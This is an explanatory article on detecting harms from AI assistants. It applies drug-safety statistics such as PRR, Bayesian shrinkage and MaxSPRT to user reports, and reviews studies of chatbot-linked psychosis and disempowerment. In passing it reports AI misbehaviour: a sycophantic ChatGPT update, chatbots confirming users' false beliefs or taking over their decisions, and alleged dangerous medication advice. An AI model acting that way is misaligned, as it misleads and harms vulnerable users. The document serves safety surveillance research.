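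Clinicians' reports would probably be more detailed, but doctors would first have to ask patients about chatbots. They also don't report everything they notice. In the Finnish survey, 38% of health workers said they hadn't always reported the reactions they suspected. Training might help, since professionals' knowledge and attitudes were strongly related to under-reporting in a 2009 review cited in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023). Mandatory reporting can add pressure, but clinicians still can't report cases they haven't recognised.

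### False and coordinated reports

Making reports easier to send also makes false ones easier to send. If one in 100,000 of the example service's users sends a mistaken report each week, that is 1,000 mistaken reports alongside the 100 real ones. A group with 1,000 accounts could nearly double the total by sending one report from each. Dai and colleagues compare this with review bombing, in which crowds flood a product with bad reviews. Paying for valid reports could encourage people to take part, but also to provoke failures on purpose.

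When a user attaches a transcript to a report, the developer can confirm that the conversation took place but can't tell from it whether the user was sincere. During the sycophancy episode, some people deliberately coaxed ChatGPT into giving dangerous answers. Those answers were evidence that the model could respond dangerously, but not of how often it did so in ordinary use.

Automatic filters could discard genuine warnings that resemble a coordinated campaign. In April 2025, many people posted similar complaints about ChatGPT within a few days, a pattern that a campaign could also produce. It would be safer for the developer to group similar reports, count each account once, and have people investigate a random sample from each group, including those that look suspicious.

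## Finding warning signs in user reports

Leaving aside mistaken reports, the number of reports that a developer receives is a product of three numbers:

reports = conversations × rate of harmful outputs × reporting rate.

The developer knows only the number of conversations, so a rise in reports could mean either more harm or more complaining. Outsiders usually don't even know that number. Abraham, Chen and colleagues describe the same problem in public databases of AI incidents in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). For self-driving cars, they could divide incidents by the miles that companies reported to California. For deepfakes, the best substitute they found was the number of people who had bookmarked deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub. They concluded that statistical models alone can't turn incident counts into a measure of risk.

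### Comparing the mix of reports

Drug-safety analysts also lack a reliable denominator, so they ask whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about other drugs. This is called disproportionality analysis. If a new drug's users report every reaction twice as often, the number of reports doubles but each reaction's share stays the same.

Suppose the developer of the example service has collected 7,000 reports, including 1,000 about a new version of its model:

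| | Medication advice | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| Other versions | c = 60 | d = 5,940 | 6,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = 3% / 1% = 3.

The reporting odds ratio, or ROR, uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = (30/970) / (60/5,940) = 3.06.

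The two are close when the complaint is a small part of all reports. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) gives a common rule for flagging a drug, which requires a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square of at least 4, high enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Here chi-square is about 25, and the 95% interval for the PRR runs from 1.9 to 4.6, so the new version easily meets the rule.

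A PRR of 3 doesn't mean that the new version gives bad medication advice three times as often. If the update had also fixed a bug behind 500 of the other complaints, medication advice would make up 30 of 500 reports and the PRR would be 6, even though the advice was no worse. If the new version instead produced five times as many reports of every kind, medication advice would make up 150 of 5,000 and the PRR would still be 3, so the PRR can't show that a version has become equally worse at everything.

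Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, cite an estimate that more than 66% of published disproportionality analyses over-interpret their results, for example by claiming that a drug caused a reaction or by calculating its risk from reports alone. A high ratio is a reason to read the reports and look for other evidence, and harm is still possible when the ratio is low.

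### Ratios based on few reports

The ratio of actual to expected reports is unstable when the expected number is small. Analysts calculate the expected number by assuming that every drug has the same mix of diagnoses. In an example from *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data*, seizures make up 1% of all diagnoses and patients taking the antifungal drug itraconazole have 800 diagnoses, so the expected number of seizures is eight. But if the expected number is 0.1, a single report gives a ratio of 10. A developer who tracked 1,000 combinations of version and complaint, each with 0.1 expected reports, would find at least one report, and therefore a ratio of at least 10, in about 95 of them by chance.

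Empirical Bayes methods deal with this by pulling each ratio towards what is typical of the whole database. The pull is strong when there are few reports and weak when there are many. A simplified version, which assumes that most ratios are near 1, is

adjusted ratio = (observed + 2) / (expected + 2).

The 2s are invented here. Real methods, such as the Gamma Poisson Shrinker, estimate the strength of the pull from all the combinations in the database. All four cases below have a raw ratio of 3:

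| Reports observed | Reports expected | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 300 | 100 | 3.0 |

America's drug regulator, the FDA, uses a form of the Gamma Poisson Shrinker on its reports, and the World Health Organization's database uses another Bayesian method, according to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*. Analysts using the Gamma Poisson Shrinker usually require the lower end of a 90% interval for the adjusted ratio to be at least 2.

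Shrinkage reduces false alarms, but it also delays real ones. If a version tripled the rate of some complaint, the developer might dismiss the first three reports as noise. One doctor's report about bromide would not trigger an alarm under any of these rules, so someone has to read reports of severe harm individually, whatever their ratio.

### How the comparison goes wrong

More reports won't correct a biased ratio. Suppose a newspaper says the new version gives bad advice about medicines, and that version's users become three times as likely to report such advice. If the version usually had 10 medication reports per 1,000, it would now have about 30, and its PRR would be close to 3 even though the model hadn't changed. If the article made users of every version more likely to report, the ratio would barely move. Publicity about one product can also affect reports about similar ones. Cutroneo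 and colleagues mention reports of muscle breakdown with other statins after cerivastatin left the market. They suggest checking how the ratio changed over time, though they note that recent studies have found publicity matters less than people once thought.

A common complaint can hide a rarer one, an effect called masking. If the new version also cut its answers short and 2,000 people complained, 30 of the 3,000 reports would be about medication advice. That is 1%, the same as for other versions, so the PRR would fall to 1 and the warning would disappear. The developer could recalculate the PRR without the complaints about cut-off answers, but only after suspecting that they were masking another problem.

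Masking can also come from the comparison group. In *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations*, one drug, methylphenidate, accounted for 51.3% of the reports in the comparison pool. Using methylphenidate alone as the comparator amplified the other drugs' signals 4.8-fold. According to the study, serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mostly affects rarely reported reactions. These reactions are the most similar to rare harmful outputs, and an assistant's newest version may well account for most reports about that assistant, as methylphenidate did in the comparison pool.

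Duplicates are a simpler problem. If 21 of the 30 medication reports were copies of the same viral conversation, there would be 10 distinct cases among 980 reports, and the PRR would again be about 1. Software can easily match identical transcripts, but separate accounts of the same event from a patient, his wife and his doctor are harder to recognize as duplicates.

The ratio can also change because different people use the product. Doctors often give newer drugs to sicker patients, who would have had more problems anyway. Similarly, if a new AI version came with a feature for managing prescriptions, its users might ask about medicines three times as often, and the PRR could reach 3 even if each answer was as safe as before. The developer could compare only users who had asked about medicines, but a narrow comparison can hide real harm. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer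 drug that damages the heart. The signal for heart damage may vanish when analysts compare the drug only with other cancer drugs, because many of those damage the heart too.

### Comparing reports with users

A developer knows how many people use each version, but disproportionality analysis doesn't use this information. Before proposing aggregated individual reporting, Dai and Raji worked on a test that does, described in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025). The test checks whether a group's share of reports is larger than its share of users. A group could be men under 30, or everyone who received a particular batch of a medicine.

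The test looks for groups whose share of reports is more than β times their share of users. Relating these reports to harm requires a report-to-incidence ratio, the probability that someone files a report divided by the probability that someone is harmed. This ratio can differ between groups because some people are more willing to complain or more likely to complain by mistake.

By Bayes' rule, a group's over-representation equals its members' probability of reporting divided by the average user's:

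(share of reports) / (share of users) = P(report | group) / P(report).

Each probability of reporting is a probability of harm multiplied by a report-to-incidence ratio. So

over-representation = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio / average report-to-incidence ratio),

where relative risk is the group's probability of harm divided by the average. If the over-representation is at least β, and the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, then

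relative risk ≥ β/b.

In one example, a group files at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and no group's report-to-incidence ratio is more than 25% above the average. Members of the overrepresented group are then at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as likely to be harmed as the average user.

The same test works for model versions. If the example service's new version handled 10% of conversations but accounted for 30 of the 90 medication reports, its over-representation would be 3.3. With b at 1.25, its rate of harm would be at least 2.7 times the average, ignoring sampling error. Publicity and duplicate reports would still affect this result, but the 2,000 complaints about short answers wouldn't, because the test uses only medication reports.

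Whether a group's over-representation in reports reflects greater harm depends on b, how likely its members are to report a harm relative to the average user. Nobody can measure b from reports alone. If b were 2, a group with 1.75 times its expected share of reports could have been harmed less than average. Studies of drug reactions have found reporting differences much larger than twofold. Mistaken reports can also inflate a group's share. If they outnumbered real ones by ten to one, a group that made mistaken reports 65% more often than the average user would have 1.5 times its expected share of reports even if none of its members had been harmed.

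### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried their test on the VAERS reports of myocarditis after Covid vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, estimated each group's share of vaccinations from government figures, and processed the reports in the order they arrived. They allowed a 10% chance of wrongly flagging any group. The table shows how many reports one version of the test needed before it flagged young men and boys, and the date in 2021 when that would have happened.

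| Over-representation tested (β) | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61 reports, 23 March | 241 reports, 8 May |
| 2.5 | 69 reports, 28 March | 259 reports, 11 May |
| 3.0 | 80 reports, 5 April | 302 reports, 15 May |

The dates for boys are later partly because regulators didn't authorise the vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds until May. The numbers of reports are impressively small, but Dai and colleagues already knew which reaction to examine, though they argue that case studies in early 2021 would have suggested it. Even without a vaccine, young men get myocarditis more often than most people, so their over-representation alone couldn't show that the vaccine was the cause.

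Their mortgage experiment was harder, and it let them check the answers. They used 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants to three large American lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They defined harm as a lender rejecting someone with healthy finances, judged by debt relative to income. No reports existed, so they simulated three patterns of complaining among rejected applicants. In the first, 90% of those with the healthiest finances complained, and 10% of those with the worst did. In the second, everyone complained. In the third, the 90% and 10% were reversed. They ran each simulation with 100 random orderings of the reports.

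| Who complains | β = 1.2: reports needed | True relative risk of flagged group | β = 1.8: reports needed | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone rejected | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The figures are averages for the first group that the test flagged. Encouragingly, these groups had been harmed more, even when most complaints came from the wrong people. But the result is better than the theory guarantees. When everyone complained, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.3 times the average, so guaranteeing a relative risk of 1.2 for every group would have required a β of about 2.8.

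The test also takes much longer as β rises. At 100 reports a week, the example service would need about three years to collect 16,425. The test takes longer to flag a small group than a large one with the same relative risk, which is a disadvantage if most harmful outputs go to a few vulnerable users. Lenders record applicants' race, sex and age, but a developer may not know which of its users are vulnerable.

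### Checking the reports every week

A developer wants to notice a problem as soon as possible, so it will probably test the reports every week. Each test adds another chance of a false alarm. If an ordinary test at the 5% level is repeated weekly for a year on accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 30%. Tracking dozens of types of complaint raises it further.

Vaccine researchers solved this with sequential tests, which set a stricter threshold to allow for all the looks. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, explain the one that America's Vaccine Safety Datalink uses on weekly health records. It is called the maximised sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT. If c is the number of cases so far and μ is the number expected if the vaccine is harmless, the test statistic is

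LLR = μ − c + c × ln(c/μ), when c is greater than μ.

The statistic compares how well the data fit the most likely increase in risk with how well they fit no increase. The investigators raise an alarm if it ever reaches a critical value, and stop when μ reaches a limit they set in advance.

Suppose the example service's new version is expected to receive two medication reports a week. The developer plans to watch it for ten weeks, or 20 expected reports, and requires at least three reports before any alarm. The critical value for a 5% chance of a false alarm over the ten weeks is then 3.29. If the new version receives exactly four reports a week, the statistic is 0.77 after one week, 3.09 after four and 3.86 after five, so the alarm comes in week five. Real counts fluctuate, so the alarm can come sooner. If the underlying rate is twice the expected rate, Kulldorff and Silva's tables give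 a 94% chance of an alarm, after a little over three weeks on average.

Without the minimum of three reports, a single report in the first 50 minutes would raise an alarm. Requiring three lets the developer use a lower critical value later. In this example, the minimum raises the chance of catching a doubling from 92.1% to 93.6% and slightly shortens the average wait. Kulldorff and Silva recommend setting the minimum between three and six.

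MaxSPRT limits false alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by bias. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) tested it on 93 outcomes that a swine flu vaccine shouldn't cause, such as a bruised toe. Each month for nine months, they compared vaccinated people with patients from the year before. Without bias, 5% of the outcomes would be expected to raise a false alarm.

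| Correction | False alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% |
| Bias correction only | 10.8% |
| Both | 5.4% |

The bias correction estimated the comparison's usual error from the harmless outcomes. A developer could do something similar with complaints that a model update couldn't have caused, such as forgotten passwords. If those also rose after the update, people were probably reporting more of everything. The correction made little difference when Schuemie and colleagues compared each person's weeks after vaccination with the same person's other weeks, because that comparison already had little bias.

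Improved record-keeping can mislead investigators too. In early Vaccine Safety Datalink work, an older whooping cough vaccine seemed to cause fewer seizures than its replacement, although trials had suggested the opposite. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* attributes this to strong trends in recorded seizures, most likely because data collection had improved. Similarly, making an AI assistant's report button more prominent could increase reports of harmful outputs even if those outputs had not become more common.

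### Betting against the assumption of safety

MaxSPRT requires a limit on how long surveillance lasts, but a developer may not know how long a version will stay in use. A newer kind of test uses e-values, which remain valid no matter when the developer stops. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) defines an e-value as a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if nothing is wrong.

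It works like a bet. Someone starts with a stake of 1 and bets repeatedly that the new version is over-represented by more than β. If it isn't, the odds give the bettor no expected profit, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 is therefore grounds for an alarm, however often the developer checks. In the myocarditis results above, Dai and colleagues' test multiplies the stake after each report by

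1 + λ × (x − βm),

where x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 if not, m is the group's share of users, and λ is the size of the bet. The test chooses λ from earlier reports, before it sees the next one.

Suppose the new version handles 10% of conversations, β is 2, and λ stays at 1. Each medication report about the new version multiplies the stake by 1.8, and each one about another version multiplies it by 0.8. If the new version's true share of reports is 20%, the gains and losses average out. With 30 reports about the new version and 60 about others, the stake grows to about 70, well past 20. A developer testing five versions at once would need a stake of 100 to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, so these 90 reports wouldn't be enough.

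The calculation assumes that reports arrive independently. Five copies of one report about the new version would multiply the stake by about 19, so a single viral post could almost trigger an alarm by itself.

Removing duplicates after a test creates another problem, because sequential tests usually assume that old data won't change. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* (Silva and Maro, 2026) gives the example of four illnesses after vaccination. If the vaccine were harmless, each illness would have a one-in-three chance of falling within the risk period, so all four would fall within it only 1.2% of the time. If investigators later find that one illness fell outside the period, the chance of a result at least that strong rises to 11.1%, but they have already raised the alarm. Silva and Maro suggest deciding in advance how many cases might later drop out and setting a stricter threshold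 to allow for them.

### What has to change for AI

A drug stays the same for years, while a developer may replace a model within weeks. If the example service replaced its new version after two and a half weeks, the chance of detecting a doubling in medication reports would fall from 94% to about 51%. The developer could combine the reports for several similar versions, but a fault in only one of them would then be harder to detect. A developer can also alter a model's behaviour overnight by changing its instructions, as OpenAI did in April 2025, so each report needs a record of the instructions as well as the model.

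Drug regulators sort reports using a standard medical dictionary, MedDRA, but analysts may still need to combine separate terms such as "acute kidney injury" and "subacute kidney injury". Nobody has an equivalent list for everything an AI assistant might say. If a category is as broad as "bad health advice", a new problem with advice about epilepsy medicines could go unnoticed among thousands of other complaints, while a category as narrow as "told someone to halve their epilepsy pills" may never receive three reports.

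Developers also have to avoid testing a pattern on the reports that suggested it. Someone who reads 1,000 reports will probably find some odd pattern in them by chance, and a test on the same 1,000 will then seem to confirm it. Defining the pattern from the first batch of reports and testing it only on later ones is safer, though it takes longer.

Software can sort reports written in ordinary language. In *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing*, Kelly, Stanford and colleagues (2026) used it to study reports on pelvic mesh, an implant that caused some women severe chronic pain. Australia's regulator withdrew pelvic mesh as a treatment for prolapse in November 2017. Kelly and colleagues used a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, to find reports about pain among 102 reports on pelvic mesh and 130 on other kinds of mesh.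 They then applied the PRR, a Bayesian method and MaxSPRT every quarter, correcting for repeated testing. All three could have raised an alarm in the second half of 2014, about three years before the withdrawal.

The study is probably the closest model for reports about AI, but it benefited from hindsight. Kelly and colleagues already knew that pain was a real problem, and they chose the topic model's cutoff partly by checking which settings gave early and consistent alarms. The results were unstable when they compared pelvic mesh with all other medical devices instead of with other mesh.

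The topic model found all 70 pelvic mesh reports that clinicians had classed as being about pain, but it also wrongly included seven of the other 32. In 1,000 simulations with realistic sorting errors, every method still raised an alarm eventually, though the date varied. When Kelly and colleagues shuffled the labels to remove any real difference, false alarms occurred in fewer than 0.5% of simulations with MaxSPRT, 3.3% with the Bayesian method and 4.9% with the PRR.

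Sorting errors would matter more for the example service than for pelvic mesh, because pain appeared in most mesh reports but medication advice appears in only a few of the service's. If software wrongly labelled 5% of all other reports as medication advice, it would count about 79 of 1,000 reports for the new version and 357 of 6,000 for the others. The PRR would fall from 3 to 1.3, below the usual threshold for an alarm. Having people check every report labelled as medication advice would restore the PRR to 3, but they would have to read about 435 reports to confirm 90.

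## Linking an answer to what happened to the user

A warning sign in user reports shows that people are complaining more about something. To learn whether an assistant's answers are hurting people, an investigator has to find out what people did after reading them. A transcript rarely includes this, and it can't show what would have happened if they had read a different answer.

### Facts missing from the transcript

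Suppose someone asks the example service how to eat less sodium, and it suggests a salt substitute made from potassium chloride. This is good advice for most people, but the substitute can cause a fatal heart rhythm in someone whose kidneys can't clear potassium. If 10,000 people receive this answer, 300 might have advanced kidney disease, and perhaps 100 of those mention it. A grader can recognise the danger in those 100 conversations, but the other 200 look the same as the harmless ones.

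The developer can avoid part of this problem by judging each answer on what it contains. If the standard requires a warning about kidney disease, a grader can check all 10,000 answers for that warning. This gives a usable count of harmful outputs, but not of injuries. Most people who received no warning have healthy kidneys, and some people with kidney disease may have received the warning and ignored it.

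Some harm leaves even less evidence in the text. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that can occur even when no message is overtly unsafe. A developer could see that someone was typing at four in the morning, but not whether they were losing sleep or worked night shifts.

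### Signs of harm in Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, Sharma and colleagues looked for both the potential for harm and signs that it had occurred. They drew a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the study mostly measured disempowerment potential:

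| Type of potential | What the conversation could do | Severe example from the grading guide |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Give the user false beliefs | An assistant encourages someone who wants to invest their life savings because they think the moon's phases predict Bitcoin's price |
| Value judgement distortion | Replace the user's own moral judgement | A user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance |
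| Action distortion | Take over personal decisions | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life |

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining conversations, about 110,000, from "none" to "severe". It found severe reality distortion potential in 0.076% of all conversations in the sample, or about 1,140. The other two types were rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, which the study treats as a risk factor for harm, not as harm itself.

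Risk was highest in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

To check the grading, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is good agreement, but 50 conversations are too few to measure rare mistakes. If Opus wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076% rated severe. The Haiku filter also missed some cases. In a test on rated conversations, it discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for potential.

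Even with perfect grading, 0.076% wouldn't be the share of people injured. One person can have many such conversations. A user whose false belief is confirmed may drop it the next day, or may have held it for years and been about to act on it anyway.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations (about 720 in the sample), users had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them. In 0.018% (about 270), users had taken actions they appeared to regret. Some had sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives, then came back upset and said things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear cases of distorted value judgements, which people may not notice until years later.

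The study describes about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential, which would put the share that led to actual harm at roughly one in ten. Dividing 0.048% by 0.076% does not give the share of severe cases that led to harm, because the search for actual harm also covered conversations with moderate potential.

Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. This is plausible, but they had only a handful of confirmed examples for developing these graders, so false alarms could outnumber the cases the graders missed.

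### Why the potential for harm seemed to rise

The study looked for changes over time in its 500,000 rated conversations, which Anthropic keeps for longer than ordinary ones. The share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

The new models may have contributed to the rise, but a change in the models alone should have produced a sudden jump, and the rise took several months. Users also talked more about risky subjects, but this can't fully explain the rise because the rate also rose within those subjects. People may have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

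Better models could raise the measured rate without causing more harm. If they make fewer basic mistakes, people leave fewer complaints about those mistakes, and conversations with disempowerment potential make up a larger share of the rated conversations.

### Harm in psychiatric records

Doctors can see outcomes that a developer can't. Researchers in Denmark searched the clinical notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 181 notes on 126 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. Two researchers read the notes independently and agreed that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients, most often by worsening delusions. Notes on 32 patients described uses that seemed constructive, such as learning about an illness or relieving loneliness.

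The computer scientist Ehud Reiter argues in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that data from healthcare providers is probably the best way to get representative figures on harm. However, this study's figure of 38 patients, or 0.07% of the total, doesn't measure how common harm is, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots and would have missed patients who never mentioned them. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the research, calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research: AI chatbots may worsen mental illness*. He also thinks the number of such notes rose over time partly because staff became more aware of chatbots.

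Some of the 38 patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot. Delusions often involve whatever technology is around, and people had delusions about radio and television long before ChatGPT. The researchers say their study doesn't show a direct causal link.

That caution can disappear when others repeat the finding. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an online monitor of AI incidents. *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the monitor about the Danish study, states that chatbot use "directly led to" worsening mental health and even suicides. Anyone who used the monitor to count harm would count these possible cases as proven.

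Research on other mental health problems has a similar weakness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found 119 relevant articles, 36 about dependence on chatbots and only seven about psychosis. People who depend on chatbots tend to have more mental health symptoms. Chatbots may be making the symptoms worse, or people who already feel bad may rely on chatbots more.

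### What case reports and lawsuits can establish

A good case report can trace how one person came to harm. In the bromide case, the blood test was strong evidence that bromide caused the man's psychosis, but the link to ChatGPT rests on his memory. The case still makes it credible that a chatbot's answer can lead to poisoning, though it can't show how often this happens.

Psychosis is harder to explain when there is no poison to measure. Shah and Morrin had excerpts from their patient's chats but concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. They suggest that clinicians ask patients which models they use, how often and for what purpose.

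*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis. It argues that the evidence so far can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but can't establish that they cause or worsen psychosis. Some patients tell their doctor that they use a chatbot but not what they have told it, so the doctor lacks the most useful evidence. Østergaard wants clinicians to publish more cases with their patients' consent, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. More cases would help show which kinds of conversation come before a crisis, but they wouldn't include people who had similar conversations and stayed well.

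Lawsuits can sometimes bring together evidence that researchers can't get, because a court can order a company to hand over transcripts and can examine the claimant's medical records. Until that happens, the public mostly has one side's account. In October 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis, lawsuit alleges* described a claim by David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state. He says ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He alleges that he was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it.

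A full transcript could show what ChatGPT told Rosenthal, but not whether the advice caused his crisis, because someone who is becoming ill may also be more likely to seek advice and ignore a doctor. A civil court usually has to decide only whether the claimant's account is more likely than not to be true, and many cases settle without a finding.

Diel and colleagues describe case-level reports and untested legal claims as neither representative nor causal. That description seems right for untested claims and for estimating a rate by counting cases. It is a little too strong for a case like the bromide poisoning, where the doctors could explain each step from the purchase to the hallucinations.

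### Illness that would have happened anyway

When hundreds of millions of people use a product, many will fall ill shortly after using it by coincidence. Vaccine researchers deal with this by comparing the number of cases they observe with the number they would expect without the vaccine:

expected cases = number of people × length of the period × background rate.

A 2019 review by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues pooled studies from many countries and estimated that 26.6 people per 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 26,600 of the example service's 100 million users would develop one each year, or about 510 a week, even if the assistant had no effect. Since these people use the service every week, nearly all of them would fall ill within days of a conversation. If 1% of their families contacted a journalist, there would be about 270 alarming stories a year.

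Stories therefore can't show that the assistant is causing psychosis, and a low number of them doesn't show that it is safe. The New York Times found nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, far fewer than the number of psychotic disorders expected among ChatGPT's users, because the newspaper found only a few of the cases. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania can't be compared with the background rate, because it includes people who were already ill.

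Even an investigator who found every new case would need an accurate background rate. The 95% interval in Jongsma and colleagues' review runs from 22.0 to 31.7 per 100,000, or 22,000 to 31,700 expected cases. That range is too wide for the investigator to detect an extra 1,000 cases caused by the assistant. Users may also differ from the general population. Psychosis often begins in early adulthood, and if the service's users were young enough to have a background rate of 40 per 100,000, an investigator who used 26.6 would wrongly blame the assistant for 13,400 cases.

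This comparison works much better for very rare illnesses. Suppose the example service's users would normally have one case of bromide poisoning a year in total. The chance of five or more cases in a year would be about 0.4%, so five cases would justify an urgent search for a common cause. That cause might be something other than the assistant, such as a popular video.

### Comparing a person with themselves

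Investigators can avoid having to find the right background rate by comparing different periods in the same person's life. In a self-controlled study, they include only people who had the outcome and check whether it happened more often during or soon after exposure than at other times. Each person's genes, childhood and long-term diagnoses are the same in both periods, so these can't explain a difference.

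For example, imagine that 120 users go into hospital with mania during a year, and that each had four weeks of very heavy chatbot use and 48 weeks of lighter use. If use made no difference, about nine of the 120 admissions would fall in the heavy weeks. If 27 did, the ratio of the two rates would be

(27/4) / (93/48) = 3.5.

Admissions would be 3.5 times as frequent in weeks of heavy chatbot use, but this might not mean that chatbots cause mania. People who are becoming manic often sleep less and talk more, so heavy use could be an early symptom. Investigators could leave out the two or three weeks before each admission, but they would miss any harm that develops quickly.

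A change that users didn't choose allows a better comparison. OpenAI's sycophantic update reached ChatGPT's users within two days in April 2025, whether or not they were becoming ill. Investigators could compare each person's days on that version with their days before and after it. But everyone received the update at about the same time, so a holiday or a news event that week could affect the results. The update also lasted only a few days, which is too short to study harm that takes a month to appear.

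Self-controlled studies are hard to use for suicide because someone who dies has no later period for comparison. Serious illness can cause a similar problem if patients lose access to their phones in hospital.

### Linking conversations to health records

Most of these comparisons require knowing both what a person read and what happened to them, but the developer has the conversations and hospitals have the diagnoses. With users' consent, an independent organisation could match the two and give researchers only a grade for each conversation and the date of each diagnosis, without names or transcripts.

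Even following a million consenting users might not be enough to link harmful outputs to what happened to the people who received them, because such outputs are so rare. If every harmful output from the example service went to a different person, about 5,200 of the million users would receive one in a year. Only one or two of those 5,200 would be expected to develop a psychotic disorder that year without the harmful output. If harmful outputs tripled the risk, there would be about four cases, and that many could easily occur by chance.

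Starting with people who have become ill is more efficient. In a case-control study, researchers might compare the previous year's conversations of 1,000 newly diagnosed patients with those of 1,000 similar people who stayed well. About five people in the healthy group would have received a harmful output. If harmful outputs tripled the risk, about 16 of the patients would have received one. That difference would be much better evidence than four cases among a million users, though not conclusive. The study would also require access to only 2,000 people's conversations.

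People who are paranoid or ashamed of their conversations may be less likely to consent to having them linked to their medical records, and they may also be the people most at risk. Medical records also miss anyone who never sees a doctor. If the developer deleted conversations after 30 days, some could be gone by the time a user fell ill, so people would have to consent beforehand.

In an August report for the US Congress, Greene-Sanders (2026) notes that much of what is known about people's interactions with chatbots comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. Greene-Sanders suggests Congress consider funding longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. Such studies would be more useful if companies agreed to supply conversations, because people may not accurately remember what a chatbot told them months earlier.

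### Releasing a change to users at random

The most convincing way to test a change in an assistant is to give it to a randomly chosen group of users. Those users and the rest then have about the same mix of ages, illnesses and habits, so if they later differ by more than chance would explain, the change is probably the cause. Sharma and colleagues call for randomised trials for similar reasons. If Anthropic had first given Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 to a random half of users, it could have separated the models' effects from changes in what people talked about.

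The difficulty is the number of users. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of an outcome in the two groups, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂)/(p₂ − p₁)²

users in each group. To detect a doubling from 1 to 2 per 100,000, that is 7.84 × 0.00003/0.00001², or about 2.4 million. One group would have about 24 cases and the other about 47.

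| Rate with the old version, per 100,000 | Rate with the new version, per 100,000 | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 24,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 240,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.4 million |
| 1 | 1.5 | 7.8 million |
| 1 | 1.2 | 43 million |

The developer could easily assign two groups of 2.4 million users, which together are less than 5% of the example service's users. Finding out what happened to them is harder. If only one user in ten agreed to share health records, the developer would have to assign 24 million to each group. If the records also missed half the cases, each group would need about 47 million.

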